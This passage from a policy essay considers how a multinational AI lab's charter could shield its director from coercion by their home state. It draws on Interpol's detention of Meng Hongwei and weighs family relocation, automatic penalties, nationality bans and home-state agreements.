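The charter could weaken the home state's hold over relatives by offering the director's household the right to live in the host state before the job begins, with police protection if they need it. Their right to stay should not depend on the director keeping the job. Otherwise a government that forced the director out could also get the family sent home.

Existing treaties offer less protection. The General Agreement promises the families of Interpol's staff the same protection and help with repatriation in an international crisis as diplomats' families. But a state need not give this to its own nationals, and repatriation would not protect a family from its own government.

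In 2018 France protected Meng's family without such a rule. His wife, Grace Meng, said she had received threats after he disappeared, and French police were protecting her and her two children in Lyon, according to the South China Morning Post. A written guarantee would have changed little for her, but it would matter more in a host state that was afraid of offending the home state.

Even if the lab offers to relocate the director's family, parents, siblings and friends will usually stay behind, and some spouses will not want to give up their careers. A home state that controls exit permits might also refuse to let the family leave, so the board should not give the director any powers until the family has arrived.

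### Penalties for the home state

Under Interpol's General Regulations, a country that owes its contributions for both the current and the previous year automatically loses its vote in the General Assembly, except on constitutional amendments. The Assembly may waive this penalty. No comparable penalty applied to China for holding Interpol's president in secret.

A joint lab's charter could copy the mechanism. If the director's home state detained him or her, the lab would ask for an independent visitor to see the director alone. If no visit took place within seven days, the state would lose its vote and its access to unpublished research and new models until it allowed one. The penalty would apply to secret detention, not to arrest as such, so a government with a real criminal case could avoid it by allowing the visit.

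Under this rule, if Interpol had asked on 5 October, China would have had until 12 October to produce Meng or lose its vote. Losing one vote among 192 at the Dubai assembly would probably not have persuaded China to produce him. A member of a joint AI lab would lose far more, and it would know this before deciding whether to detain the director.

The penalty has to be automatic because a powerful member could otherwise block it. In Forethought's plan, enforcing the project's agreements would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with more than half, could block any penalty. The charter could prevent this by denying the home state a vote in its own case, but enforcing the penalty against the United States would be harder because half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. The other founders could use the kill switches, but that would shut down their own lab.

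A penalized state might also leave. In July 2026 Chad became the fifth country in recent months to start withdrawing from the ICC, after Venezuela, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, according to The Straits Times' *International Criminal Court faces challenging search for new prosecutor* (2026). Venezuela's departure shows that membership alone may not keep states in, but it doesn't show how they respond to penalties, because Venezuela complained of geographical bias. The lab could discourage leaving by keeping the departing state's investment and ending its access to the models at once.

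### Barring nationals of coercive states

A lab could avoid many of these difficulties by never appointing a director from a country that coerces its nationals. Candidates for Interpol posts often face this kind of objection, as Alexander Prokopchuk of Russia did in 2018. Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome* (2025) argued that electing a Turkish candidate would have been a disaster because of Turkey's record of abusing Interpol. Both candidates lost, but Interpol's members did not bar their countries, nor did they bar China after Meng's detention.

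Somebody would have to decide which states were coercive. If the board voted on it, members would probably spare their allies. Independent experts could apply published criteria instead, but the result would depend heavily on which criteria the founders chose.

If the test were whether a government had tried to coerce international officials, China, Russia and Turkey would fail, and so would the United States. It has imposed sanctions on Khan and others at the ICC and announced a campaign against the court, according to *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (Quell, 2026). The US government could reply that it never joined the ICC and that these officials threaten its sovereignty. But it also subjected its own nationals at the UN to loyalty checks in the 1950s. Even Latvia might fail a strict test, since it kept a member of the European Central Bank's Governing Council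 from his duties without giving the EU's Court of Justice sufficient evidence.

A narrower test could bar a country's nationals from serving as director if its law allows the authorities to hold a public official for months without a lawyer. China would fail because liuzhi allows this, while the United States would be more likely to pass. This test is fairer because it addresses a specific danger to the director, and a country could pass by changing its law. China would still see that the rule excluded its nationals, even if the charter didn't name China.

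A ban on Chinese directors might make China less willing to join. Forethought left China off its list of founders because it presumed that the United States would object, but it wanted China to join later and left Taiwan off the list partly to make this easier. If China stayed out and trained its own advanced models, the lab would have a safer director but less influence over the most dangerous AI. But states do join organizations whose top job they are unlikely to get. By convention, an American has led the World Bank since its foundation, and China is a member. China might accept a similar understanding if the lab offered it enough, though a written ban would be more humiliating than a convention.

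*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes starting with a smaller group, a partnership of "bridge powers", and lists robust rule of law among their advantages. A lab of such countries might not need a ban at first. The question would come up again if the lab invited a great power to join or wanted to hire a director from outside its membership.

Nationality is also a poor measure of how exposed a person is to government pressure. A Chinese-born scientist with a Canadian passport and parents in Beijing may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto, yet a ban based on nationality would admit the scientist and exclude the citizen. It would also exclude exiles, who may have the strongest reasons to resist their government.

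The lab could instead require an agreement with the candidate's home state before the board could confirm a director. That government would have to accept the immunity and the waiver procedure without reservations, let the director's household leave the country, and agree to the penalties for secret detention. The same rule would apply to American, Chinese and French candidates, so no one would have to draw up a list of coercive states.

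This rule would let a home government veto a candidate it dislikes, such as a dissident, by refusing to sign. The board could make an exception for someone who had already left the country with their family and promised not to return during the term. If a government signed the agreement and then broke it, the director's powers would still lapse after 48 hours, and no one could open the weights with the director's approval alone.
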